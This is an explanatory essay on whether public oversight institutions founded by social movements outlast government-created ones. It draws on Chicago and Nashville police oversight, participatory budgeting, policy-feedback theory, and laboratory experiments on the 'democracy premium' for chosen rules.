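# Whether bottom-up origins make public oversight institutions for AI more durable

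## What counts as public oversight, as a bottom-up origin and as durability

Public oversight institutions are standing bodies or recurring procedures through which members of the public watch, question or restrain a government agency, a company or a technology. A civilian board that reviews complaints against the police is probably the most familiar kind. Some exist because a social movement fought for them, sometimes for decades, and others because a mayor, ministry or legislature decided to set them up.

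A public oversight body that people fought for may outlive one that officials handed down, since the people who won it will presumably defend it. If so, this matters for AI, where public oversight is too new to have a long track record. The claim is hard to check because "founded by a movement" and "lasted" can each mean several things, and even once both are defined, a simple comparison of survival rates can give the wrong answer.

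Public oversight institutions are a type of participatory institution, meaning one that gives members of the public a defined role in public decisions. Other types include participatory budgeting, in which residents decide or advise on part of a public budget, and citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lottery study a question and make recommendations. *"More" or "Better" Institutionalization* (Goldfrank, Ross and Welp, 2026) limits the category to processes that the state sanctions and excludes participation driven only by civil society or private actors. So a campaign group that films police stops on its own initiative does not count, because it has no defined role in any decision.

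### Police oversight in Chicago

Chicago is a useful everyday example because it has tried so many versions of police oversight. The current one dates from a 2021 city ordinance. Residents elect a council in each of the 22 police districts, the council members nominate people for a citywide commission, and the mayor picks the commissioners. Part of the job is to make sure police department policies are based on what communities need.

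*The path to civilian oversight in Chicago*, a history by the city's Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability (CCPSA), describes the long effort that led to the commission. Martin Luther King and the Chicago Freedom Movement called for a citizens' review board in 1966 but did not get one. In 1973, the Black Panther Party and a multiracial coalition held a conference on community control of the police, where they pushed unsuccessfully for elected boards with power over police policy in every district.

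The bodies the city set up in those years were different. It created a Police Board after a 1960 scandal over officers who were committing burglaries. In 1973 it added an office of civilian investigators inside the police department. It replaced that office in 2007 with an authority outside the department, then replaced the authority with a new office after a 2016 council vote. Meanwhile, one coalition began campaigning in 2012 for elected councils that could hire and fire the police superintendent, and another formed in 2016 around a milder plan. The coalitions merged their drafts in 2020, and more than two thirds of the aldermen voted for the result.

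### Who started a body, and what it rests on

Such bodies differ in who started them and, separately, in their legal footing. A body is movement-founded if organised citizens started it, or if the state created it because organised citizens demanded it. It is government-created if officials or legislators started it without organised public demand for it. Either kind may have no legal basis, or may rest on an executive decree, a local ordinance, a statute or a constitution.

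An oversight body's origin does not determine its legal basis, though the two are easy to confuse if one assumes that movements create informal bodies and governments create statutory ones. Chicago's 2021 commission was founded by a movement and rests on an ordinance. A mayor's advisory panel is created by government but may rest only on the mayor's signature.

An institution's legal basis alone could affect whether it survives. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), a study of US federal agencies, sets out the usual reasoning. The executive can end an agency that rests on a decree, but only the legislature can end one that rests on a statute. Statutory agencies also find it easier to build support among the legislators who authorise and fund them. If movements tend to win statutes while officials tend to issue decrees, movement-founded bodies will last longer because of the statutes,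 and officials could get the same durability by legislating.

How well an institution's legal footing protects it also depends on who is attacking it. Nashville's police oversight board was established by an amendment to the city charter, which is about the strongest legal basis a city can provide. But the Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 591* (2023) overrides any local ordinance or charter provision on police oversight that conflicts with it. The charter protected the board against a hostile mayor or council, but not against the state.

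Coding who founded a body is the harder task, since most cases mix movement demand with state enactment. A movement cannot pass an ordinance, so nearly every movement-founded body with a legal basis also depended on an official act, and many government-created bodies were preceded by protest. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, cites a survey of 97 civilian police oversight bodies in which nearly eight in ten had followed a local crisis over excessive force or racially biased policing. Such a crisis tends to produce both angry residents and officials who want to be seen acting, so its occurrence doesn't establish who started the body.

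This is why the definition requires an organised demand for the specific body that was created. Chicago's 1973 office of civilian investigators is a hard case. The coalition that year wanted elected district boards, but after a commission's report the city put civilians inside the police department instead. Under the definition, the office counts as government-created, though someone could fairly argue that it would not have appeared without the coalition's pressure.

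Porto Alegre in Brazil, the best-known home of participatory budgeting, is hard to classify for another reason. Bua and Bussu (2020), in *Between governance-driven democratisation and democracy-driven governance*, trace it to grassroots movements and a sympathetic party, the Workers' Party, which won the city's elections in the late 1980s. Calling Porto Alegre movement-founded is right but incomplete, because the movement had allies in office from the start. Bua and Bussu use "democracy-driven governance" to mean participation that movements build by moving into the state, and Mansuri and Rao (2013), in *Localizing Development*, make a related distinction between "organic" and "induced" participation.

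Existing data rarely help with this. The largest database of participatory institutions in Latin America, LATINNO, covers 18 countries between 1990 and 2020. In *Codebook for the LATINNO Dataset*, Pogrebinschi (2021) told coders to record the type of organisation in charge of each institution and to grade its legal footing from 0 (no law or government policy) through 1 (only an administrative act or programme) to 2 (legislation or the constitution). The codebook has no field for who demanded the institution. A researcher who used "organisation in charge" as a proxy for origin would classify Chicago's commission as government-created.

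A body's constituency is the set of organised groups willing to defend it now. These may not be the groups that founded it, since a movement can dissolve after getting a board created, and a board set up by officials can gain loyal defenders later.

### Durability, influence and capture

Durability covers whether a body still exists, whether it still meets and works, and whether it keeps its powers. A body can score differently on each.

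An institution can continue to exist while doing little of its work. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, found that about 52% of international economic organisations met at least once a year and made some progress on their stated task. Nearly 38% were what Gray calls zombies, with an open office and some activity but little progress, and around 10% were essentially dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988, went eighteen years without a full meeting, yet one standard dataset codes it "1" from its founding onwards, the same as a body in daily use.

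Those percentages cover organisations of states, not police boards, but the distinction applies to both. In the later *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past level, and cautions that a stagnant organisation that keeps meeting can retain its legal authority and institutional memory until political conditions change. A quiet oversight board might therefore be defunct, or it might become active again after another scandal.

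Nashville shows why an oversight body's powers should be assessed separately. Voters approved the city's oversight board in 2018 by 59% to 41% (Metro Nashville, *Mayor Freddie O'Connell Provides Update*). Under a 2023 state law, cities could keep only review committees with no power to investigate misconduct allegations (Associated Press, 2023), and the mayor appoints all the members (WPLN, *Nashville's Community Oversight Board looks for a path forward*). The city had to build the new body from scratch and lay off the old board's staff, who could apply for the new jobs (Nashville Scene, *Community Oversight Won Big Despite the Campaign to Defeat It*).

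Whether Nashville's board survived depends on the definition. Lewis, in counting federal agencies, treats one as ended if its name, location and function have all changed, even if staff and some functions carry on. By a rule like that, the board probably ended. It would count as surviving if the test were only whether the city still has a civilian body for police oversight. Reporting the three parts separately avoids having to choose between these answers: the original board is gone, a successor replaced it, and the successor did not receive the power to investigate.

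None of this measures influence, meaning how far a body's words or actions change decisions. A committee can exist for thirty years, meet every month and keep its statutory right to give advice, yet have all its advice ignored. Goldfrank and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for processes that engage citizens only symbolically, to legitimise existing policies. Conversely, a temporary body can change one big decision and then close.

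Capture means that a body comes to serve those it should oversee, or another narrow group, instead of the public. Co-optation is the related process of bringing critics into a body in a way that quiets them without giving them power. Both are hard to detect from a body's output alone. According to CCPSA, Chicago's 2007 review authority drew heavy criticism for finding nearly all police shootings justified. Captured investigators would produce that pattern, but so would honest investigators with weak powers or, in principle, a run of shootings that were in fact justified. Distinguishing these explanations would require examining how the authority handled individual cases.

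Capture can also help an oversight body survive, since a police department has little reason to attack a board that always agrees with it. Goldfrank and colleagues cite Venezuela's community councils as a case where legal formalisation did not prevent manipulation. A single "success" score that combined survival and independence would hide cases like this.

### Why a raw comparison of survival rates misleads

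Even if researchers settled these questions, collected data on a few hundred boards, and found that movement-founded ones survive more often, they could not conclude that the founding route was the reason.

An invented example shows the problem. Say a board lasts ten years with probability 0.7 in places where the public is organised, meaning that unions, neighbourhood associations and campaign groups are active, and with probability 0.3 in places where it is not. Who founded the board makes no difference at all. Movements, however, can only win boards where there is an organised public to do the winning, while governments create boards equally often in both kinds of place. With a hundred boards of each origin:

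| Origin and place | Boards founded | Alive after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Movement-founded, organised public | 100 | 70 |
| Movement-founded, unorganised public | 0 | 0 |
| Government-created, organised public | 50 | 35 |
| Government-created, unorganised public | 50 | 15 |

The survival rate is 70% for movement-founded boards and 50% (35 plus 15) for government-created boards. The founding route has no effect in this example, so the gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from where the boards are. If *m* is the share of movement-founded boards that are in organised places and *g* is the same share for government-created boards, the gap is (*m* − *g*) × (0.7 − 0.3), which here is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

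Writing about institutions and economic growth in *The Last Instance*, the political scientist Przeworski argues that if conditions determine which institutions can exist, institutions may do no more than transmit the effects of those conditions. Przeworski compares this to a basketball game in which one team is seven feet tall and the other barely five. Even with fair rules and an impartial referee, the difference in height, rather than the rules, would explain the score.

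The obvious solution is to compare boards in places where the public is similarly organised. Within organised places, the example gives 70% for both origins, so the gap disappears. But no movement-founded boards exist in the unorganised places, so the comparison cannot show what would happen to one there. Researchers also have to measure how organised the public was before the board was founded. If the fight for a board leaves behind groups that go on to defend it, then organisation five years later is partly a result of the movement, and adjusting for it would remove a real effect.

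The bias could also work against movements. If people mostly organise where officials are hostile to oversight, and hostile officials shorten a board's life, movement-founded boards will look weaker in the raw figures than they are.

Counting only the bodies that still exist also introduces survivorship bias. In the invented example, a directory drawn up after ten years would list 120 boards and omit the 80 that closed. Movements founded 70 of the listed boards, or 58%, but only half of all 200. Real directories of current boards also omit those that closed. Many early American procedures for reviewing complaints against the police were short-lived because they lacked money and other resources, according to the City of Alexandria's *History of Civilian Oversight*.

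Two counts of US federal agencies show how much this can matter. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman looked at the 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27, or 6%, had ended. His set could not include an agency created in 1935 and abolished in 1950. Lewis followed every agency on the government's own lists that was created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of 426 had ended by the close of the period. That is 59%, though the article prints 62%. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, Kaufman covered only executive departments, and Lewis left out advisory commissions, the category many oversight boards would fall into.

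Nobody has a full list of participatory institutions. Fiket, Pudar Drasko and Allegretti (2026) note in *Towards an Innovative Democracy* that estimates of how often such institutions become permanent rest mostly on published articles and a few research networks, which are likely to over-represent the cases that somebody found worth writing about.

The last trap is to study only existing boards, which leaves out campaigns that never won one, such as Chicago's in 1966 and 1973. In Nashville, the idea of an oversight board resurfaced in the 1990s without success, as WPLN recounts. The campaigns that did win boards had stronger organisations, better timing or friendlier officials, and any of those might also help a board to last.

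The sociologist Doug McAdam has made this complaint about research on social movements as a whole. In McAdam, *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success*, the argument is that scholars pick famous movements and so exaggerate how common movements are. McAdam and Hilary Boudet therefore started from 20 American communities facing proposals for risky energy projects, whether or not anyone protested, and found a movement in exactly one. (*Exactly one* depends on the definition: *To Act or Not to Act*, an article about 20 communities facing proposals of this sort, counts movements in ten.)

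To use invented numbers again, if 100 campaigns demand a board, 20 win one and 14 of those boards last ten years, then 70% of movement-founded boards last ten years, but only 14% of campaigns produce lasting oversight. A fairer study of police boards would copy the energy project design, starting with every city that had a serious police scandal in a given period. It would then track which cities had an organised campaign, which got a board and how, and what happened to each board.

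## Why a movement's founding role might help or harm an institution

A study of that kind might find that boards won by campaigns last longer than other boards in similar cities. The simplest explanation would be that the campaigners are still around. They remember what the board was for, they know each other, and they will turn up at the council meeting to oppose a proposal to halve its budget. The political scientists Tulia Falleti and Thea Riofrancos have a theory of participatory institutions that starts from the groups that fought for them.

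But founders can defend a body from the inside only if officials let them stay there. In *Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance*, Fung and Wright describe how Chicago's mayor and police department shut neighbourhood organisations out of the city's community policing programme, in which residents regularly meet officers to work on local safety problems. Those organisations had earlier pushed the programme's original design towards more participation. Fung and Wright think the meetings probably got worse without them, because the organisations had trained residents and their organisers were harder for officers to intimidate. The meetings continued, so a count of surviving programmes would not have shown the loss.

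Chicago's Local School Councils, which give parents and residents a say in running individual schools, kept their outside supporters. Community groups helped the councils fight hostile central administrators between 1995 and 2000, and by mid-2002 the school system's leaders were signalling that they wanted a more cooperative arrangement. One case can't show whether the councils would have lost their authority without that help.

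Taking part in the founding may also change how people regard an institution's decisions. Rousseau held that obeying a law one has made for oneself is a form of freedom. A more modest version is that residents who helped write a police board's rules will accept its rulings more readily, even when it dismisses their own complaints. But the board depends most on acceptance by police officers, who usually had no part in the campaign and may have fought it. Residents also move away, and after twenty years most of the people living under the rules will not have helped write them.

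### Bargaining power

Fung and Wright use "countervailing power" to mean whatever reduces the advantages that powerful people and organisations normally have. A parents' organisation that can stand up to school administrators is one example. They argue that participation usually fails without it, partly because someone has to write a new body's rules. If the public is weak at that point, the rules will tend to favour interests that are already organised. Such rules can restrict the agenda, limit who takes part and reduce the body to giving advice that officials may ignore.

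A police department facing no organised opposition can offer only an advisory panel, but one facing a citywide coalition might have to accept a board with its own investigators and access to police files. If boards with stronger powers last longer or have more influence, the movement that won those powers deserves some of the credit.

Fung and Wright also argue that a body's volunteers need outside organisations behind them for as long as it operates, even if its rules are fair. Police officers and teachers are full-time professionals who can protect their prerogatives while appearing to cooperate with volunteers. Without outside support, Fung and Wright expect co-optation and "participatory window dressing", even where the original impulse came from below. Their argument is therefore mostly about the support a body has now. It gives no reason to expect that a movement-founded body whose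 movement has dissolved will do better than a government-created one with strong allies.

A group that is good at campaigning for an oversight body may not be good at working inside it. Fung and Wright treat this as a serious obstacle. National campaign groups organise around central decision points, while much participatory work is local. They are more skilled at pressure and publicity than at solving practical problems. They also hold their supporters together with stories about clear villains and victims. Someone who has spent years describing the police as brutal may find it hard to go through patrol schedules with a district commander, and may lose supporters by trying.

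A dispute over forests in Quincy, California, shows how a movement can split over whether to support a participatory arrangement. After decades of conflict about logging, about twenty environmentalists, timber businesspeople and local officials started meeting in the town library. The group grew and wrote a management plan for about 2.5 million acres. The Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and other large national organisations opposed the plan, but a local Audubon chapter backed it. The national groups worried mainly that it would set a precedent for similar talks in places with few or no organised environmentalists, where industry might dominate. Congress passed the plan anyway in 1998.

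How much this matters for public oversight probably depends on the institution's job. A board that investigates complaints needs people who will keep pressing a reluctant department for documents, which campaigners already know how to do. Fung and Wright are writing about collaborative problem-solving, so the difficulty they describe looks greater for a body that works with the department on policy, as Chicago's current commission does. They also find that local groups adapt more easily than national ones. A community organisation in Oakland, for example, protested to get more money for schools in poor neighbourhoods while helping to govern some of those schools.

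### Supporters who arrive later

An institution's defenders need not come from the movement that founded it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviews research on "policy feedback", the effect of existing policies on later politics, and notes that interest groups often become active after a policy is adopted, not before. In one example, from Theda Skocpol's history of pensions for US Civil War veterans, veterans organised to demand still better pensions after the government had made them more generous.

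A programme gives the people who benefit from it a reason to organise. It may also make organising easier by providing money, members or access to officials. In Sweden, unions had authority over unemployment funds, which gave workers an extra reason to join. Once beneficiaries have organised, they can punish politicians who threaten the programme, so repealing it is politically riskier than it would have been at the start. A guest interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, adds that durable policies also lead firms and consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and that such policies tend to weaken and divide their opponents.

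If oversight works like this, officials could create a board first and it could gain a constituency later. Rahman's *Policy-making as Power-building* argues for bringing a wider range of groups into policymaking bodies to build countervailing power. Fox's *Contested Terrain* (2020) looks for ways international development projects could build such power, which is a demanding test because local elites so often capture these projects.

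The benefits of police boards, however, are harder to see than those of pensions. A pensioner gets a payment every month and knows who sent it and what losing it would mean. The benefits of police oversight are spread across a whole city and consist largely of harm that didn't happen, such as a beating that an officer decided against. Galvin and Thurston point out that policies can resist repeal and still fail to mobilize supporters, for example when people can't see them or trace them to the government. An oversight board could easily end up in that position. Boards that handle individual complaints may do a little better, since each complainant gets something specific from them, although a complainant who loses may do little to defend the board.

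Meanwhile, the burdens of oversight fall on a small group that notices them. George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture builds on a similar imbalance between concentrated and scattered interests. Pierson cites David Vogel's account of how American business responded to the regulations of the early 1970s. Because the new laws applied across many industries, executives became more aware of their common interests, and firms formed or revived lobby groups such as the Business Roundtable. A new police board might likewise prompt its opponents to organise faster than its supporters. In 1993, Pierson considered the evidence on interest groups only illustrative and thought nobody yet knew how common such effects were.

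### After the campaign ends

The founding movement may also disappear. In *Poor People's Movements*, Piven and Cloward (1979) studied the unemployed workers' and industrial workers' movements of the 1930s and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements in the United States. They concluded that mass defiance, such as strikes and civil disobedience, won the concessions, and that most of the movements' formal organisations collapsed as the movements subsided. They argued that protest by the poor is possible only during major social upheavals, which are rare.

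This would mean that the public has the most power in the year it wins an oversight board and much less in later years, when the board needs defending. A council could then leave seats empty or let the budget shrink with little public opposition.

Piven and Cloward acknowledge a large exception: the industrial unions became permanent and went on protecting their members. They attribute this to the advantages of being located in mass-production industries. Campaigners for a police board rarely have that kind of leverage. They may, however, be able to rely on organisations that existed before the campaign and will outlive it, as civil rights campaigners did with Black churches in the South. A board whose supporters came from churches and unions may still have allies after the campaign ends.

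In *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, Massad argues that disruption can't have produced Section 7a, the 1933 provision on workers' right to organise, because strike activity was very low when Congress passed it. If that is correct, at least some concessions depend less on unrest than Piven and Cloward suggest, but it doesn't follow that the organisations that win them will last.

Organisations that survive may change in the process. Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party in the early twentieth century, argued that even a party committed to equality would come under the control of its leaders. A large organisation needs full-time officials, who gain expertise, contacts and control over information that ordinary members lack. This makes them hard to replace, and they start to care more about protecting the organisation and their own place in it. Piven and Cloward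 say they reached very similar conclusions about the membership organisations they studied. These were prone to rule by a few insiders and to growing close to elites, and both tendencies blunted the militancy that had given the movements influence.

The same could happen on an oversight board if the campaign's leaders hold its seats for fifteen years. They might come to see the police chief more often than they see the residents they represent. This is close to what the sociologist Philip Selznick meant by co-optation.

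The argument about oligarchy applies better to influence and capture than to survival. Entrenched leaders have good reason to keep an institution running, so oligarchy might even help it last. The problem also isn't specific to movements, because a mayor's appointees can become just as entrenched. Elections, term limits and selection by lottery all restrict how long insiders can stay, but they also remove people who have learned how the police department works.

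### Attachment to one party

Movements usually need a political party to pass their proposals, and the party's support can become a liability. Fung and Wright describe how a politician who opens a government agency to the public can build a constituency of people who benefit and then support that politician. But the next party in power has a reason to dislike a body that produces supporters for its rival. Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre was exposed to this risk from the start because of its close ties to the Workers' Party.

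Polarisation probably makes the problem worse. In 2019 Pierson and the political scientist Jacob Hacker edited a journal issue on how to design policies that last. According to the publisher's summary, *About this issue* (American Academy of Political and Social Science, 2019), polarisation and economic inequality have made it much harder to win broad acceptance for programmes that might once have built their own support. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019), an article in the issue, analyses the reverse process, in which opponents mobilise during or after enactment, supporters lose power, and the policy becomes less likely to take root.

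Some evidence suggests that policy backlash has become more common. *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* uses New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that mention policy backlash, and identifies the 2010s as a period of heightened opposition. It also finds that backlash had spread from civil rights to areas such as health, trade and immigration. These counts partly reflect how readily journalists use the word "backlash", so they are a rough guide at best.

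An attack can also increase support for its target. In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu use the fight over the 2010 US health insurance law to argue that a threat of repeal draws attention to a policy and triggers loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Support can therefore grow even when the parties disagree sharply. A police board would probably gain less support this way than health insurance did, since few residents would feel its closure as a personal loss.

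People can also associate a body with a party when no movement asked for it, as with a mayor's pet project. A body's policy area may matter more than its association with a party. Bezerra and colleagues found in *Between Deinstitutionalization and Resilience* that Brazil's national participatory councils suffered most under President Jair Bolsonaro where their policy area clashed with the government's agenda and the councils were weak.

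### What governments can provide

The case for government creation is mostly practical. Officials can give a board a budget, staff, an office and legal powers on its first day. Chicago's campaigners, by comparison, spent nine years turning a proposal for elected councils into an ordinance. Professional staff can also defend a programme before the public does. US Social Security had few pensioners to defend it in its early years, but its administrators helped protect it from cuts during the Second World War.

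A board that relies for its existence on the officials it oversees is vulnerable because they can withdraw their support. A mayor who sets up a board during a scandal may lose interest when the scandal fades, and the next mayor may never have been interested. Even without abolishing the board, the executive can refuse to fill vacancies or hint that next year's budget depends on a less critical annual report.

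Much of this dependence comes from the board's funding and legal footing, and it remains even when a campaign wins the board. A publicly funded board still gets its money through the council, as other public bodies do. Conversely, legislators could create a board without any public demand and guarantee it a fixed share of the police budget, which would give the mayor less leverage over it.

### Three rival hypotheses

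Several of these arguments are therefore about something that tends to accompany a movement's founding role but could exist without it. There are three possible explanations for a gap in survival between institutions founded by movements and other institutions.

The origin hypothesis is that a movement's role in founding a body itself protects it, perhaps because people regard the body as theirs. Movement-founded bodies should then outlast government-created ones with the same legal footing and the same constituency today. The constituency hypothesis is that present support protects a body, whoever founded it, so movement-founded and government-created bodies with equal support should last equally long. The legal-footing hypothesis is that a body's durability depends on how hard it is to abolish formally, so bodies established by statute should outlast those established by decree, whoever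 founded them.

| Two bodies differ only in | If origin matters | If constituency matters | If legal footing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded them | Movement-founded body lasts longer | No difference | No difference |
| Organised support today | No difference | Better-supported body lasts longer | No difference |
| Statute or decree | No difference | No difference | Statutory body lasts longer |

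The table presents the hypotheses separately, but more than one could be true. Bezerra and colleagues, for example, treat a council's resilience as a combination of its institutional design, including its legal basis, and how embedded it is among the people and groups active in its policy area. The two might also reinforce each other, because repealing a statute normally takes long enough for a body's supporters to organise, whereas a decree can abolish the body before they have time to do so.

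Founding could still matter even if the evidence favored the constituency hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of movement-founded boards and 40% of government-created boards have strong support after five years. Boards with strong support have a 75% chance of surviving the next decade, and the others have a 25% chance. Then 65% of the movement-founded boards survive (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), compared with 45% of the government-created ones, even though boards with equal support survive at the same rate whoever founded them. If the movements' campaigns produced the extra support, they caused the entire difference of 20 percentage points. Officials would then need another way to build that support for their own boards to last as long.

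The most informative cases are bodies in which the three factors pointed in different directions when a hostile government tried to close them. One example would be a movement-founded council that rests on a decree and has lost its movement. Another would be a council that officials created by statute and that few people outside government care about.

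## Experiments on rules that people choose and rules imposed on them

Bodies like these are rare, and researchers can't control which factors occur together in real politics. In an experiment, however, they can randomly choose which groups get a say over a rule and impose the same rule on the rest. If the groups then behave differently, the difference must come from how they got the rule.

Economists call the extra effect of a chosen rule the "democracy premium", or sometimes the "dividend of democracy". It is relevant to the origin hypothesis because it would give people a reason to keep supporting a body they helped found. But these experiments measure compliance with a rule, usually for less than an hour, and compliance is at best one of the things that make an institution durable.

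### A vote on a fine

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested for a premium with 276 undergraduates at Brown University. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous groups of four, with a randomly chosen partner from the group in each round. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

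The students then voted on whether to change the payoffs for another ten rounds. The change took 12 points from anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. This was in effect a fine, although the instructions didn't contain that word.

| Your choice | Partner's choice | Your points without the fine | Your points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
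| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

With the fine, the best reply to a cooperating partner is to cooperate (50 points against 48), but the best reply to a defecting partner is still to defect (40 against 10). A student's best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating earns 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, and defecting earns 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better only if 2*p* is greater than 30(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 30/32, or about 94%. A student who sees a one in ten chance of meeting a defector therefore does better on average by defecting.

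The fine makes cooperation possible, but whether people cooperate still depends heavily on what they expect of each other. This makes it a good test case, because a vote might change those expectations. A penalty large enough to force everyone to comply would work equally well whether the group chose it or had it imposed.

After the vote, the computer randomly decided whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke ties. If it ignored them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. The students learned whether their votes had counted and which payoffs they now faced, but not how many people had voted each way.

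Only 53% voted for the fine, even though cooperation had fallen from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

### Separating the vote from the voters

In the first round under the fine, 72% of students cooperated in groups that had chosen it and 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it. That gap of 22 percentage points overstates the effect of choosing the fine, because the groups that chose it contained more people who wanted it. In those groups, 76% of members had voted for the fine, compared with 52% in the groups that had it imposed. People who vote to fine defectors may be more cooperative to begin with. A raw comparison of oversight boards would be misleading for the same reason.

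The random override deals with this because everyone voted, including the students whose votes the computer then ignored. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed only in whether their group had made the decision. The method requires that a student's vote be unrelated to the other members' votes. The researchers checked this, and the spread of votes across groups looked as it would if everyone had voted independently.

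The percentages cooperating in the first round after the vote were:

| How the student voted | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer | Fine rejected by the group | Fine withheld by the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82 | 58 | 24 | 24 |
| Against the fine | 41 | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| Everyone | 72 | 50 | 18 | 15 |

Students who had voted for the fine cooperated more when their group had brought it in than when the computer had, by 24 points. Students who had voted against it behaved the same way in both cases. When there was no fine, its supporters cooperated equally rarely whether the group's votes or the computer had decided the matter, so having the votes counted changed how they responded to the fine, not how cooperative they were in general.

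To get an overall figure, Dal Bó and colleagues weighted both kinds of voter by their shares in the groups that chose the fine. On that basis a chosen fine raised cooperation by 50 points and an imposed one by 36, so the effect was about 40% larger when the group had chosen it. (The percentages in the article actually give 35 for the imposed fine, which would make the premium slightly bigger.)

Part of the premium could come from the information that a successful vote gives people. A student who hears that the group chose the fine can infer that at least half of its members wanted it, and may therefore expect more cooperation. To test this, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 new students and told some of the groups with an imposed fine that at least two of the four members had voted for it. Supporters of the fine in those groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below the 82% among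 supporters in groups that chose the fine. By this estimate, the information explains only about a fifth of the premium.

The premium among supporters also lasted through all ten rounds, at between 20 and 32 points, though the estimates for single rounds are imprecise. Opponents of the fine in groups that had chosen it became more cooperative after a couple of rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. Their cooperation then gradually declined again. If something similar happens in real institutions, a committed minority could make a rule work for a while among people who never wanted it.

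A stricter test, which compares only groups that split two against two, gives weaker results. Chance decided both whether these groups got the fine and whether it was chosen or imposed, so they should be alike in all other respects. Over the last ten rounds, their members cooperated 52% of the time under a chosen fine and 44% under an imposed one. But only eleven of these groups ended up with the fine, so a gap of that size could easily be luck.

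### Where the premium appears and where it doesn't

The premium might extend to rules that people had no part in choosing. In another experiment at Brown, in 2010, 300 students each belonged to two pairs at once, with a different partner in each. For each pair, a student had 20 points to keep or put into a shared pot, and every point in the pot paid 0.6 points to each partner. The students voted on a fine of 0.3 points for each point kept. Even with the fine, a student earned more from keeping a point (0.7 points) than from contributing it (0.6). Some students had the fine adopted by vote in one pair and imposed by the computer in the other, while a control group had it imposed by the computer in both.

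Students who had voted for the fine in both pairs gave an average of 16.6 points where the vote had brought it in and almost as much, 15.7, where the computer had imposed it, compared with 12.1 in the control group. Students who had opposed the fine in both pairs showed no clear effect of either kind.

So winning one vote seems to have made supporters more willing to comply with a rule they hadn't been asked about. The evidence is fairly thin, because the estimate shrank from 3.7 points to about 3 and became only marginally significant once the analysis controlled for students' characteristics. Because the students made both decisions at the same time, the experiment can show whether the premium spreads from one setting to another, but not whether it lasts from one year to the next.

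Oversight bodies, including Chicago's police commission, more often work through representatives than direct votes. In sessions at Hamburg University between 2016 and 2019, participants played a game like the one with the 12-point fine, except that one member of each group decided whether to adopt the change. Some groups elected this leader, and others had one chosen by lottery. In the first round afterwards, cooperation was about 17 points higher when an elected leader had introduced the change than when the computer had. For leaders chosen by lottery, the difference was half a point.

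Much of the full 47-point estimate of the premium for elected leaders comes from groups whose elected leader had turned the change down. Only about a quarter of their members cooperated, less than half the rate in groups that got the same unmodified game from the computer. The estimate is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it includes the harm from a decision against the change as well as the benefit of a decision for it. The sample is also very small, with twelve elected leaders who brought in the change and six who turned it down.

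For some tasks, people may perform no better under rules they choose than under rules imposed on them. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) asked 216 students at the University of York to add up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, with the internet available as a distraction. The students worked in groups of three and were paid either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on the pay scheme, and the computer chose it for the rest.

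When the computer chose the pay scheme, students gave about 41 correct answers under piece rates (being paid per answer) and 21 under flat pay. Groups that had voted for piece rates gave about 48, but they contained more than their share of people who were good at the task. Correcting for this lowers the figure to just under 45, which is not clearly different from 41.

The correction weights each kind of voter by their share of all voters, instead of their share of the groups that chose the policy. The same paper applied it to the earlier Brown data. Supporters of the fine made up 53% of all voters and opponents 47%, and under a chosen fine, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents had cooperated. The corrected average is 0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 40, or about 61%, which is 13 points higher than the 48% under an imposed fine. The original finding of a premium therefore holds up under a different method,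 while the new task shows no effect.

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether people's payoffs are linked. In the Brown game, a student gains from cooperating only if their partner cooperates too, whereas at York each student's pay depended only on their own sums. If this is right, a vote helps mainly by changing what people expect others to do.

Some parts of police oversight resemble the Brown game. An officer who reports a colleague's misconduct may be shunned if no one else does it, but has less to fear if most officers do. Handing over a file a board asks for is more like the adding task, because an officer's reasons depend less on what other officers do. A premium would probably help more with getting officers to report misconduct than with getting them to hand over files.

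Markussen and Tyran (2023) review this kind of research in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* and conclude that the premium is too inconsistent to treat as established. They cite about two dozen papers that found a positive effect and 16 that found a mixed, absent or negative one. These counts don't measure the effect's size, but they show that the 2010 result isn't universal. The negative effects tend to appear among people the majority overruled.

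Culture seems to matter too. A Swiss experiment found that a mild fine increased contributions more when people had voted for it, but when other researchers repeated it in China, people cooperated more under an imposed fine. Markussen and Tyran also cite positive results from Uganda, Indonesia and Egypt, so the benefit of voting doesn't seem to be limited to rich democracies.

Group size is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to cities. One experiment in the review found a much stronger premium in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. The explanation is that a vote in a small group is a useful signal of what the other members will do. Markussen and Tyran say that little is known about large electorates. If signalling drives the premium, it could shrink to almost nothing in a city, which has far more voters than any laboratory group. A long public campaign might partly replace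 that signal by showing residents how many others care, though none of these experiments tested that.

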